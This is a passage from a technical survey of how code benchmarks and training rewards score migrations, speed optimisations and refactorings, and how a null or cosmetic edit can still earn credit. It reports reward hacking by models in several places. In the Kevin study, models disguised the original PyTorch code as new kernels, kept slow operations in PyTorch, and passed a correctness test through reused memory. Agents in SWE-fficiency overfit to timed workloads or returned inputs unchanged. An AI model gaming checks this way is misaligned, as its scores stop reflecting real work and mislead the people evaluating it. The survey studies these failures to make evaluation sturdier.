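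In their comparison of benchmarks, Hong and colleagues give *MigrationBench* no credit for a migration criterion separate from behaviour. That seems too harsh, since its version check is such a criterion. The check is weak, though, because an agent may be able to change the version number with a build setting and leave the code alone. For a project that already works on the newer version, that change may be all the migration needs.

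A benchmark can also remove the old technology from the machine that does the scoring. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, set 63 tasks in which an agent moves machine-learning code from PyTorch to JAX, two frameworks with very different programming styles. Their scoring machine has no PyTorch and no network connection, so the original code fails as soon as it tries to load PyTorch. A JAX wrapper that secretly calls PyTorch fails in the same way. The reward is

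R = s × (0.5n + 0.5b)

where s is the share of structural and independence checks passed, n measures how closely the numerical results match the original's, and b measures how closely behaviour matches when the program trains or serves a model. As in SWE Refactor Bench, the evidence of migration multiplies the rest, and a submission that depends on PyTorch earns nothing. Unlike SWE Refactor Bench, *T2J-BENCH* gives partial credit for behaviour. The best of 20 standard agent setups averaged 0.676.

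Feng and colleagues also wrote a reference solution for each task. These solutions average 0.980, so a correct migration can earn close to full marks. SWE Refactor Bench has no reference solutions. Scoring the original against itself shows that the checks can be passed, but not that a migrated version can pass them, so some of the benchmark's 13 unsolved tasks may be impossible rather than just hard.

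For cmark, a scoring machine with no C compiler and no copy of the old library would stop an agent from reusing the C code. Static rules like those for smaller refactorings could also confirm that the C files were gone. Neither would detect a transliteration, which contains no C. A benchmark could automate both checks and use the judge only for questions about design.

Mechanical checks can't replace the behavioural tests either. *GhostAPI-V* (2026), a study of repairing code after an internal interface changes, found that a patch can contain all the expected text and still be wrong. Other patches behaved correctly but used an implementation that the text check didn't cover.

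### What the checking costs

The audit covered 3,536 criteria at three readings each, or 10,608 readings of submitted code. Six verifiers also worked for up to an hour each on every one of 88 submissions, for a total of up to 528 agent-hours. Producing the submissions was a separate cost, averaging from $1.60 to $143.50 per task depending on the configuration.

People still have to write each task's migration criteria and set limits on what the verifiers may test. For cmark, the verifiers may explore 15 areas and must stay out of 11, including the internal layout of data and bugs in the original code. If those limits are too loose, a verifier can reject a submission for a change that the instructions allowed. The published criteria for cmark don't limit churn, which would be hard to define for a task that replaces the whole implementation.

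The results also depend on which models do the checking. The two verifiers running on Claude Opus 5 found faults in 55.7 and 53.4 per cent of the submissions they examined, while the other four ranged from 21.6 to 26.1 per cent. Without the two strongest, the benchmark would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. A stronger panel would probably accept fewer, so later scores are comparable with these only if the same models are used.

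## Optimisation benchmarks: a threshold on measured speed

When the task is to make a program faster, a benchmark can time the original and the submission without anyone reading the code. The speed-up is the original's running time divided by the submission's, so a program that drops from 10 seconds to 5 has a speed-up of 2. A null edit has a speed-up of 1, and so does a cosmetic rewrite that leaves the program no faster. The size of the diff doesn't affect the score, so a one-line change that doubles the speed gets as much credit as a 500-line change that does the same.

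The benchmark's builders still have to decide how far above 1.0 credit begins.

### Five rules for giving credit

In the formulas below, T₀ is the original program's running time, T is the submission's, and Tₑ is the running time after an expert's edit. All five benchmarks also check that the submission still works.

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, built PIE from C++ programs written for coding competitions. A submission counts as optimised if it is correct and at least 10 per cent faster. *ECO* (2025) uses the same rule and writes it as T₀ − T > 0.1 × T₀, where T₀ and T are the running times before and after the edit. This means a speed-up above about 1.11. PIE also reports an average speed-up, in which wrong or slower programs count as 1.0. When GPT-4 had one attempt and a plain instruction, 93 per cent of its programs were correct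 but only 8.5 per cent counted as optimised. One version of Code Llama averaged 1.00 although only 10 per cent of its programs were correct, so the average doesn't distinguish unchanged code from broken code.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asks models to replace PyTorch programs with faster GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Its measure, fastₚ, is the share of tasks with a correct kernel and a speed-up, T₀ / T, greater than p. A null edit, which returns the original PyTorch program, fails at p = 1 only because the speed-up must be strictly greater than p.

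**SWE-Perf.** He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Perf*, use a statistical test on 140 tasks from real repositories:

1. Run each test 20 times on both versions, after a warm-up, and discard outliers.
2. Reduce the original's times by x per cent, starting with x = 0.
3. Check whether the reduced times are still significantly longer than the submission's (p < 0.1 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank).
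4. If they are, raise x by one point and repeat. The score is the last x that passed.

A null edit should score about 0. It can pass the first check by luck, but that check only tests for a gain of zero. By comparison, the experts' own edits average 10.85 per cent, and the best system in the 2025 results reached 2.26 per cent.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of a submission with that of the expert's code instead of the original code. A submission solves one of the 102 tasks if it reaches at least 95 per cent of the expert's speed (Tₑ / T ≥ 0.95). A null edit could pass only if the expert had made the program no more than about 5 per cent faster, and the benchmark keeps only commits with significant improvements. With the threshold lowered to 0, only correctness is tested, so a null edit always passes. Claude 4 passed 70 per cent of tasks at that setting, and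 less than 5 per cent at 0.95.

Most tasks have several timing tests, so the score depends on how the speed-ups are averaged. Suppose a submission makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two speed-ups is still 10. GSO uses the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2 here and so reflects the slowdown.

***SWE-fficiency*** (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) divides the submission's speed-up by the expert's on each of 498 tasks. T₀ cancels out, leaving Tₑ / T, which GSO uses as a pass threshold and *SWE-fficiency* uses as the score. OpenHands (2026), which makes an open-source coding agent, defends this choice by arguing that if an expert achieves a 10× speed-up and an agent achieves 1.1×, calling the agent's result a success would hide most of the difference.

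| Benchmark | Rule for working code | Null edit | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | T₀ − T > 0.1 × T₀ | 0% optimised | 87.6% (GPT-3.5 with extra training, best of 8 attempts) |
| KernelBench | T₀ / T > p | 0% at p = 1, with exact timing | 43% at p = 1 (Kevin, best of 16 attempts, on a modified task set) |
| SWE-Perf | Largest gain x that stays significant | About 0% | 3.1% (MiniMax M2.1) |
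| GSO | Tₑ / T ≥ 0.95 | 0% | Below 5% (Claude 4) |
| SWE-fficiency | Tₑ / T | 1 divided by the expert's speed-up | 0.348 (MiniMax M3) |

The PIE, KernelBench and GSO results are from 2025 or earlier and describe old models. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026), a thesis by one of GSO's creators, repeats the figure of below 5 per cent. The two MiniMax results come from June 2026 listings on LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* and *SWE-fficiency* pages. MiniMax reported both itself, and LLM Stats lists neither as verified.

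The rules can disagree about the same submission. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and an expert gets it down to 50:

| Submission | Time | PIE | KernelBench, p = 1 | SWE-Perf | GSO | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 100 s | No | No | 0% | No | 0.50 |
| Small gain | 97 s | No | Yes | 3% | No | 0.52 |
| Moderate gain | 75 s | Yes | Yes | 25% | No | 0.67 |
| Close to the expert | 52 s | Yes | Yes | 48% | Yes | 0.96 |

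*All numbers are illustrative and assume perfect timing.*

### The null edit's score on SWE-fficiency

SWE-fficiency is the only one of the five whose main score gives a null edit clear credit. In the example above, a null edit gets half marks. Ma and colleagues give a patch that fails the tests the same score as an empty one. A working patch that slows the program down scores below both. DeepSeek V3.1 submitted such patches on 18 per cent of tasks, and would have scored higher on those by returning the code unchanged.

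The overall score is a harmonic mean across tasks, which considerably reduces the null edit's credit. If the experts achieved speedups of 2× and 50× on two tasks, a null edit scores 0.5 and 0.02. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.26, but the harmonic mean is 0.038 because it gives most weight to the lowest score.

This also makes the leaderboard hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52 per cent of tasks but scored 0.148 overall, while Claude 4.5 Opus beat the expert on 43 per cent and scored 0.225. A few tasks where the expert achieved a huge speed-up and the agent achieved little can outweigh many wins.

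Ma and colleagues' main results table lacks a row for the null edit and should include one. Over the whole benchmark, a null edit scores 1 divided by the experts' average speed-up, with each speed-up capped at 1,000. If that average were 20, the null edit would score 0.05, higher than six of the 15 models in the table.

### When identical code seems to run faster

A null edit has a speed-up of 1.0 by definition, but its *measured* speed-up can be higher because other programs compete for the processor and the operating system interrupts at different moments. Shypula and colleagues tested this by timing 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool. The average speed-up was 1.12, which is above PIE's threshold of 1.11, and the top 5 per cent of pairs showed 1.91.

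If a benchmark times the original and the submission only once each, noise can push a null edit over a low threshold. Suppose repeated runs of the same code vary with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and the benchmark gives credit for any measured gain above 2 per cent. Both times are noisy, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 per cent. A null edit then gets credit 39 per cent of the time.

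Averaging n runs of each version divides the noise by √n. The table compares a null edit with a submission that really is 3 per cent faster.

| Runs of each version | Null edit credited, 2% threshold | Real 3% gain credited, 2% threshold | Null edit credited, 10% threshold | Real 3% gain credited, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 56% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 62% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 10% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
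| 100 | 0.2% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

*Calculated for normally distributed, independent noise, and rounded.*

Raising the threshold to 10 per cent and timing each version five times almost eliminates credit for null edits and takes little computing time, but it also eliminates credit for the real gain. Keeping the threshold at 2 per cent and running each version 100 times distinguishes the real gain from null edits, but takes a hundred times as much computing time as a single comparison.

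Choosing the best of several attempts makes noise more likely to push a null edit over the threshold. If a model submits eight null edits, and the benchmark times each once against a fresh run of the original, the chance that at least one clears the 10 per cent threshold is 48 per cent. The risk is higher for KernelBench at p = 1, because about half of all null edits would measure slightly above 1.0 if the noise is symmetrical.

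The benchmarks handle measurement noise differently. Shypula and colleagues avoid it by running every program in gem5, a processor simulator that gives the same time on every run. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a stricter rerun of part of KernelBench, with 128 timed runs instead of 10, and 32 warm-up runs instead of 1. Ma and colleagues reserve processor cores and memory for each task and keep only tasks where the expert's improvement is more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements. They report that scores vary by less than 0.5 per cent between evaluations on the same type of machine.

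SWE-Perf's test adjusts to the noise automatically. With 5 per cent noise and 20 runs, a null edit would score above zero on roughly 3 per cent of tests, and that score would usually be only 1 per cent. The test also takes about two percentage points off real gains, so a true gain of 5 per cent would typically score 2 or 3 per cent. SWE-Perf applies the same deduction to the experts, which keeps the comparison fair, but a model that makes many small improvements would lose most of its credit.

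More runs don't remove an error that affects every run in the same way. If the machine is busier while the original code is running, a hundred runs will only measure the wrong difference more precisely. He et al. therefore time the original code again during each evaluation instead of using stored times. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency and warn that leaderboard scores can still reflect unstable running times and the quirks of each scoring rule as well as an agent's ability.

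### What a high threshold leaves out

A 3 per cent gain may be worth little in a competition program but a lot in software that runs on thousands of machines. Ma and colleagues cite work at Google in which software changes improved busy data-centre workloads by about 10 per cent and saved an estimated millions of dollars. An improvement of that size would be right at PIE's threshold.

Small gains can also add up. Five successive changes that each cut running time by 3 per cent reduce it by about 14 per cent in total. Under PIE's rule, none of the five would earn credit if scored separately, but a single submission containing all of them would earn full credit.

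A threshold set relative to an expert has a different drawback. If the expert made a program ten times faster and an agent makes it nine times faster, Tₑ / T is 0.90, and GSO counts the attempt as a failure. That is defensible for a benchmark meant to test whether agents can match experts, but a low GSO score doesn't show that an agent made no useful improvements. It helps to report results at several thresholds, as Shetty and colleagues do, provided that one is high enough to exclude the null edit.

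### Kevin and the copied kernels

As with refactoring detectors, loopholes in a speed score matter more when the score is a training reward. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for its graphics processors. They used 180 KernelBench tasks and this reward for a correct kernel:

Reward = 0.3 + T₀ / T

An incorrect kernel earned 0. There was no threshold, so a submission that just called the PyTorch original earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. A genuine kernel could earn less. In one of the paper's examples, Kevin wrote a correct kernel that ran at 0.61 times the speed of PyTorch, which would earn 0.91.

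In early experiments with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues often saw the models return the original in disguise. They describe three ways of doing this:

- The model copied the PyTorch code into its answer.
- It wrote a faulty CUDA kernel inside a `try` statement, with the PyTorch version as the fallback when the kernel failed.
- It defined a new class that inherited everything from the original and added nothing.

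The training method made this worse. For each task, the model produced 16 answers, and the method subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If 15 answers fail and one copies PyTorch, the copy ends up almost four standard deviations above the average. This is true whether its reward was 1.3 or 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Reducing the reward for a copy therefore doesn't help when everything else fails, and the reward has to be zero.

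Baronio and colleagues did this with a format check that runs before timing. An answer gets 0 if it calls PyTorch's ready-made neural-network functions, or if it contains `try`, `except` or `pass`. They also switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could write some correct kernels of its own for training to reinforce.

The stronger model found a subtler shortcut. Some tasks combine a slow operation, such as a convolution, with several fast ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The model merged the fast operations into one kernel and left the slow one to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded with a stricter check that gives 0 to any answer containing a PyTorch functional operator.

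A speed threshold might not have caught this second shortcut, since merging operations that take little compute can still make a program somewhat faster. The shortcut might even be the right decision in ordinary engineering, because PyTorch's convolution is already well optimised. It was a failure here because the instructions said to replace the PyTorch operations. Measured speed only shows whether the result is fast enough to be useful, so the format check has to enforce that instruction.

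The check also gives no score to a correct kernel that contains a harmless `pass`, and a model could reach the library by a route the check doesn't cover. Baronio and colleagues also had to repair the correctness test. KernelBench ran the PyTorch program just before the submitted kernel, and the kernel's output could be assigned the same memory, which still held the right answers. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. They fixed this by running the submitted kernel first.

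After training, Kevin produced a correct kernel for 82 per cent of 100 new tasks, up from 56 per cent for QwQ-32B, and the average speed-up rose from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures are based on the best result from 16 attempts of eight rounds each, with a task counted as 0 if no kernel was correct. Without the format check, returning the PyTorch program for every task would score 100 per cent for correctness and 1.00 for average speed-up, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini at 38 per cent and 0.78. At p = 1.5, where copying would score 0 even with fairly noisy timing, Kevin succeeded on 20 per cent of tasks.

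A threshold in the reward itself would have stopped plain copying, but it would also have given a correct, slow kernel the same zero as one that didn't compile. Slow kernels were useful steps towards fast ones. In the paper's longest example, successive versions ran at 1.06, 0.61 and 1.19 times PyTorch's speed before one reached 1.93. When Baronio and colleagues removed the 0.3 awarded for correctness, the reward stopped improving. When they raised it to 1, the model produced correct kernels but did less to speed them up.

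### Why readability is harder to measure

The jump from 1.19 to 1.93 came largely from fixing one size in advance, which let the compiler unroll three loops. A rule based on the amount of text changed might well have rejected this change. Timing works here because speed, unlike most other goals of a code change, has a unit and a natural baseline, and anyone with the same machine can repeat the measurement. Speed is also a property of the running program, so renaming variables doesn't improve it.

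Readability has no agreed unit, so it's unclear what "10 per cent more readable" would mean. Substitutes such as line counts or the number of branches in a function are properties of the text, and a cosmetic rewrite can change them. Maintainability is a prediction about how much work future changes will take. A benchmark could measure that by timing programmers as they make the same later change to both versions, but programmers' times vary by far more than 5 per cent, and anyone who has changed one version already knows how to change the other. Reaching the precision of the 100-run row in the table above would take an impractical number of people.

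Speed alone doesn't show that an optimisation is good. Measured speed depends on the inputs, and Ma and colleagues found patches that relied on details of the timed workload, such as the expected shape of an array. One agent made a pandas function return its input unchanged, which made the function very fast but incorrect. They also describe agents' edits as often invasive, with global caches and replaced library functions that would be hard to maintain.

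The two goals conflict directly in one of their results. The task was to speed up pandas' conversion of a series into a dictionary. The expert's small, tidy change achieved a 1.38× speedup, while GPT-5 mini achieved 1.98× with a special fast path that Ma and colleagues consider harder to maintain. SWE-fficiency scores the model's version at 1.43, well above the expert's 1.0, because its formula doesn't measure how the edit changed the code.

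## Dissimilarity bonuses and minimum-change thresholds

The most direct way to stop a null edit from scoring well is to measure how much the submission changed the code. A scorer can reward change with a dissimilarity bonus, which rises with the change share d, or require it with a minimum-change threshold, which gives no credit to a submission whose d is too small. Both are easy to implement because they need only the original code and a tool that computes edit distance. The five submissions to the duplicated-block task show how these remedies affect a ranking.

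### Paying for difference

Let the tests act as a gate, which all five submissions pass, and let the score be

S = q + λd

where q is again the share of the duplication removed and λ sets the size of the bonus.

| Submission | q | d | S at λ = 0.1 | S at λ = 0.5 | S at λ = 1 | S at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: renamed and reformatted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
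| C: extracted the helper | 1 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| D: extracted the helper and rewrote other code | 1 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
| E: removed two duplicated lines | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

*All numbers are illustrative.*

Without the bonus, C ties with D and A ties with B. The bonus breaks both ties in favor of the worse edit. D beats C by 0.4λ, so any positive λ ranks D's needless rewriting above C's clean refactoring. B beats A, the null edit, although neither did any of the work and A is better because it gives a reviewer nothing to read.

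If the bonus is large enough, cosmetic changes score higher than real work. B earns 0.5λ and E earns 0.2 + 0.05λ, so B outscores E when λ exceeds 0.2 / 0.45, or about 0.44. C earns 1 + 0.2λ, so B outscores C when λ exceeds about 3.3.

A scorer that can measure q doesn't need the bonus, because A already scores 0. The bonus is tempting when tests are the only measure of quality, but every passing submission then scores 1 + λd, so any positive λ again ranks passing submissions by d alone, with B ahead of C.

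Multiplying by the bonus instead of adding it helps a little. With S = q × (1 + λd), A and B both return to 0, but D still scores higher than C.

### Capping the bonus

A cap stops the bonus from growing once d reaches a set value. With a cap at 0.20, the score is q + λ × min(d, 0.20), and C and D tie again at 1 + 0.2λ. B can no longer match C's score, and it scores higher than E only when λ exceeds about 1.33.

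The cap works here because it equals the change share of the best submission. If the cap were 0.35, D would beat C by 0.15λ. Setting the cap therefore requires knowing the size of a good edit in advance, perhaps from a reference change. Even then, a neater refactoring with d = 0.10 might remove all the duplication and still score below D, at 1 + 0.1λ.

A cap also only stops paying for churn. It doesn't charge for it, so a model has no reason to prefer C to D.

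### Demanding a minimum change

A minimum-change threshold gives no extra credit for making an edit larger than the minimum. A submission scores q if its change share d is at least the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise.

| Submission | d | Score with no threshold | Score at τ = 0.10 | Score at τ = 0.30 | Tests only, τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: renamed and reformatted | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
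| C: extracted the helper | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: extracted the helper and rewrote other code | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: removed two duplicated lines | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*All numbers are illustrative.*

At τ = 0.10, E loses credit for a real improvement. At τ = 0.30, C loses all credit while D keeps full credit. No value of τ removes B and keeps C, because B changed more of the code than C did.

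The last column still shows the problem that the threshold is meant to solve. If tests are the only measure of quality, the threshold changes the easiest submission with full marks from a null edit to a cosmetic rewrite with a change share of τ. A model can avoid the work by renaming variables until it has changed a tenth of the code, which takes an ordinary renaming tool a fraction of a second.

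The right threshold also depends on how much unrelated code surrounds the edit. If the same duplicated block is in a 1,000-line module, C's change share falls from 0.20 to 0.02, although the refactoring is identical. A threshold of τ = 0.10 would reject most correct fixes in HumanEvalFix, where the average reference edit covers about 5 per cent of the code. Setting τ to half the reference edit's change share would adjust for file size. In the original example, this again gives τ = 0.10, which rejects E and accepts B.

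A threshold on speed doesn't have this weakness, because speed is the goal of an optimization task, whereas different text is not the goal of a refactoring.

### When a longer edit might break something

The discussion so far assumes that every submission passes its tests. In practice, longer edits are more likely to break the code, which could deter a model from padding them to earn a dissimilarity bonus.

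Suppose a model can do the whole refactoring (q = 1) with any amount of extra rewriting, and the chance of passing the tests is 1 − βd. A submission that fails scores 0. The expected score is then

(1 + λd)(1 − βd) = 1 + (λ − β)d − βλd²

This is a curve that rises and then falls if λ is greater than β. Its slope is zero at

d = (λ − β) / (2βλ)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected score peaks at 1.125 when d = 0.5. An edit the size of C passes 90 per cent of the time and has an expected score of 1.08. The model therefore gains 0.045 points by adding churn, even though the churn lowers its pass rate to 75 per cent.

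Under this formula, stronger models must rewrite more code to maximize their scores, which is undesirable. They break less code, so β is lower and the score peaks at a larger d. With λ still at 1, the peak reaches d = 1, a complete rewrite, when β falls to 1/3.

With β = 0.5, a smaller bonus keeps the peak at or below C's change share as long as λ is no more than 0.625. But if tests are the only measure of quality, a null edit always scores 1, and an edit the size of C beats it on average only if λ exceeds about 0.56. That leaves a narrow range in which the bonus makes C worth attempting without also rewarding churn. Cosmetic edits eliminate even that range, because a renaming tool almost never breaks anything. With β close to 0 and λ = 0.6, renaming a fifth of the code scores 1.12, while C averages about 1.01.

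The risk of a change isn't proportional to d, since one line in the wrong place can do more harm than fifty renamed variables. This makes the problem worse, because a model can earn the bonus by editing the lines that are safest to change.

### Where such rewards exist

No published code-editing benchmark appears to add a dissimilarity bonus to its score. The nearest case is *CreativeBench* (2026), which measures creativity in programming as quality times novelty. Quality is whether the code runs correctly, and novelty is its distance from a baseline solution. That distance combines a learned representation of the code with a comparison of short runs of characters, included to penalise near-copies. However, the baseline is another answer to the problem rather than code the model has to edit, and the benchmark is designed to find solutions that differ from it.

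Most training rewards for code edits do not include a dissimilarity bonus. *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024) adds rewards for valid syntax and compilation to the RefactoringMiner reward described earlier, but does not use distance from the original code. *CROCODIL* (2026) lowers the reward as an edit grows relative to the developer's.

Rewards and filters based on difference are more common in neighbouring fields, where researchers have tested some of them.

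### Rewriting code to fool a clone detector

A clone detector is a program that recognises copied code, including altered copies. In *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) built a system that rewrites programs until a detector no longer recognises them as copies. Its 15 operations are meant to change how the code looks but not what it does. One turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, another turns `i++` into `i = i + 1`, and a third inserts junk code, such as a branch that can never run.

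A model trained by reinforcement learning picks one operation at a time. After each step, the reward depends on s, the similarity between the code now and the code one step earlier:

1. If a detector no longer recognises the program as a copy, the reward is +10 and the attempt ends.
2. Otherwise the reward is −0.5 × s.
3. If the step inserted junk code, the reward falls by a further 0.5 for each earlier junk insertion, assuming the count starts at zero.

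Zhang and colleagues define the similarity s as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer version. Unchanged code therefore has s = 1 and gets −0.5, the worst result under the second rule. Their explanation of the algorithm contradicts the formula by giving unchanged code a similarity of 0, which would remove its penalty and penalize most steps that changed something. They almost certainly meant the formula, since they describe the term as a penalty for leaving the code unchanged.

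The second rule is a dissimilarity bonus with a fixed penalty. If d is the share of the code that the step changed, −0.5 × s equals −0.5 + 0.5d. Under a plain bonus of 0.5d, the model could keep gaining points forever by switching a loop from `for` to `while` and back. The fixed penalty prevents this because no step scores above 0 until the detector fails.

The third rule exists because nothing else limits how much junk the model can insert. The penalty is 0 for the first insertion, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third, and by the seventh the total is 10.5, which is more than the reward for success.

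Inserting junk code was also among the most effective ways to make code look different. Zhang and colleagues applied two groups of operations separately, each wherever it fitted, and scored three detectors of copied code by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed copies and false alarms. The detectors averaged 0.877 after the first group, which consisted of twelve rewrites such as renaming and changing loops. They averaged 0.742 after the second, whose three operations inserted junk, replaced numbers with arithmetic, and removed comments and debugging output. If a code benchmark rewarded difference, a model would probably also find these edits, most of which are pure churn.

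The study also tests a simpler search whose objective is close to the bonus analysed above. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, looked for the version of each program with the greatest edit distance from the original. One detector's F1 fell from 0.990 to 0.739, and another's from 0.991 to 0.666. On the group's server, the search took 4.33 hours for 52,000 programs, or about 0.3 seconds per program, compared with 0.06 seconds for applying the operations at random. A model could therefore clear a minimum-change threshold with very little computation.

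### Copies and paraphrases

Paraphrasing has the same null edit problem. A good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its words, and a system that returns the input unchanged keeps the meaning perfectly. Researchers have tried several bonuses for changing the wording. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared some of them with human ratings in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*.

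The simplest is iBLEU, which subtracts the overlap with the input from the overlap with a reference:

iBLEU = BLEU(reference, candidate) − α × BLEU(input, candidate)

Shen and colleagues set α to 0.2, which would do little to penalize nearly unchanged code. In the earlier example of a 200-token function with a ten-token fix, a null edit has a BLEU of about 94, so its iBLEU is 94 − 20, or 74. The correct fix has a BLEU of 100 against the reference and 94 against the input, so its iBLEU is about 81. Raising α to 0.94 would lower the null edit's score to 0, but a submission with no words in common with either text would also score 0, and the correct fix would score only about 12.

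BERT-iBLEU is the weighted harmonic mean of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, and 1 minus the BLEU overlap with the input. An exact copy of the input makes the second quantity 0, which makes the whole score 0. In theory, this prevents a model from earning credit by returning the input unchanged.

Shen and colleagues designed a third measure, ParaScore, with a capped bonus:

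ParaScore = max(Sim(input, candidate), Sim(reference, candidate)) + ω × DS

Sim is BERTScore, ω sets the size of the bonus, and DS depends on the edit distance d between the input and the candidate, divided by the length of the longer one:

- If d is at most 0.35, DS = d × (1.35 / 0.35) − 1.
- If d is above 0.35, DS = 0.35.

A copy has a DS of −1. The value rises steeply, passes 0 at a distance of about 0.26 and stops rising at 0.35.

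The cap comes from an experiment on pairs of paraphrases of the same sentence. Shen and colleagues picked pairs that were about equally close to the input in meaning but differed in how far their wording was from it, and tested whether people rated the more distant one higher. When at least one of the pair was within 0.35 of the input, the difference in distance correlated with the difference in ratings at 0.635. When both were further away, the correlation was 0.021. They found almost the same figures in English and Chinese, though the closer group had only 192 English pairs and 290 Chinese ones.

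One of their examples shows the same pattern. For an input calling natural-language processing (NLP) a potential research field, the candidate "NLP is a promising research field" has a distance of 0.21 and a rating of 0.4. Two candidates at distances of 0.53 and 0.79 both have a rating of 1. Readers wanted different wording, but beyond a certain point, further difference didn't affect their ratings.

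The full comparison used 7,159 English candidates from Twitter and 5,550 Chinese ones. Shen and colleagues also made a second version of each set by adding a fifth of the inputs, unchanged, as candidates rated 0. The table gives each measure's correlation with the ratings.

| Measure | English | Chinese | English with copies | Chinese with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBLEU | 0.013 | 0.155 | 0.011 | 0.129 |
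| BERTScore against the input | 0.491 | 0.397 | 0.316 | 0.230 |
| BERT-iBLEU | 0.488 | 0.393 | 0.327 | 0.221 |
| ParaScore without a reference | 0.492 | 0.398 | 0.496 | 0.487 |
| ParaScore | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.527 | 0.510 |
| ParaScore with a plain, uncapped bonus | not reported | not reported | 0.358 | 0.266 |
| ParaScore with no bonus | not reported | not reported | 0.349 | 0.249 |

The near-zero result for iBLEU is little evidence for or against the subtraction, because BLEU alone did no better on the English set (−0.119). Comparing the second and fourth rows is more useful, since those two measures differ only in the bonus. The bonus made almost no difference on the original sets but helped a great deal once the data contained exact copies. Even then, BERT-iBLEU hardly improved on BERTScore, which is odd because its formula should give an exact copy a score of 0.

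The last two rows favour ParaScore's formula over a plain bonus, which was barely better than none. Unlike a plain bonus, the formula stops rising at 0.35 and subtracts a full point for a copy instead of adding 0. The experiment removed both features at once, and because the added candidates were exact copies, the penalty may account for most of the gain. Shen and colleagues concede that adding copies is an artificial way to test for difference.

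The formula doesn't carry over well to code. With q in place of the similarity terms, DS would be −1 for A, −0.81 for E, −0.23 for C, and 0.35 for both B and D. D would still beat C for any positive ω, and B would overtake E once ω passed about 0.17, a lower threshold than under the plain bonus. A lower cap would suit code better, but the more basic problem is that different wording is part of what makes a paraphrase good, whereas it is a by-product of refactoring.

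*Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) avoids choosing a bonus. It adjusts its own system until the output overlaps with the input as much as a rival system's does, then asks people to rate both for meaning and grammar. A comparison of coding models could similarly match submissions with about the same change share and compare their quality. This would stop a model from looking better just because it made safer, smaller edits, but it would not produce a score for a single submission.

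### Filters in program evolution

Some systems search for better programs by evolution. They keep a collection of programs, ask a language model to modify one of them (the parent), score the result (the child) and add it to the collection. A child that is nearly identical to an existing program wastes a run.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) filters out new programs that are nearly the same as existing ones before running them. An embedding model turns the editable part of each program into a list of numbers, and the system compares the new program's list with those of programs already in the same part of the collection. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards it if it isn't.

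The filter was tested on one geometry problem, packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting every program with a similarity score above 0.95 brought substantial gains over having no filter, and adding the judge brought only marginal ones. These gains were in how fast the search improved per program, and they don't show that 0.95 separates useful edits from useless ones.

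This filter is a minimum-change threshold, and it avoids most of the trouble described above. It gives no credit for difference, so the score of a child that passes still depends on how well it packs the circles. A wrong rejection also does little harm because the model can try again, whereas in a benchmark a submission like E would lose all its credit for the task.

Small edits matter in these searches too. Lange and colleagues' system started from strong solutions to ten programming contests and raised their scores by about 2.3 per cent on average with changes that stayed close to the original algorithms. In one contest, caching some results and adding a new kind of search step would have moved the entry from fifth place to second. Their prompt also instructs the model to make targeted improvements rather than rewrite the whole program, which guards against unnecessary changes.

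Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, put the penalty in the score, which their system can also use as a training reward:

| Result of the edit | Score |
|---|---|
| The reply contains no edit | −0.4 |
| The child is the same as its parent | −0.3 |
| The child crashes, times out or gives no solution | −0.2 |
| The child gives an invalid solution, such as overlapping circles | −0.1 |
| The child gives a valid solution | Its measured quality |

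A null edit scores below a program that crashes, so a model that is unsure how to improve the parent will score higher if it changes something. EditProgress, by contrast, scores a null edit above a wrong one.

Without the penalty, copying would be the best policy late in a search. The best known packing has a total radius of about 2.636, and almost any change to a program that finds it will make the result worse. Wang and colleagues therefore also penalise a child that matches any program in the collection, which can hold 10,000. They remove comments before comparing programs, so a model can't avoid this penalty by adding a comment. Renaming a variable would still seem to avoid it.

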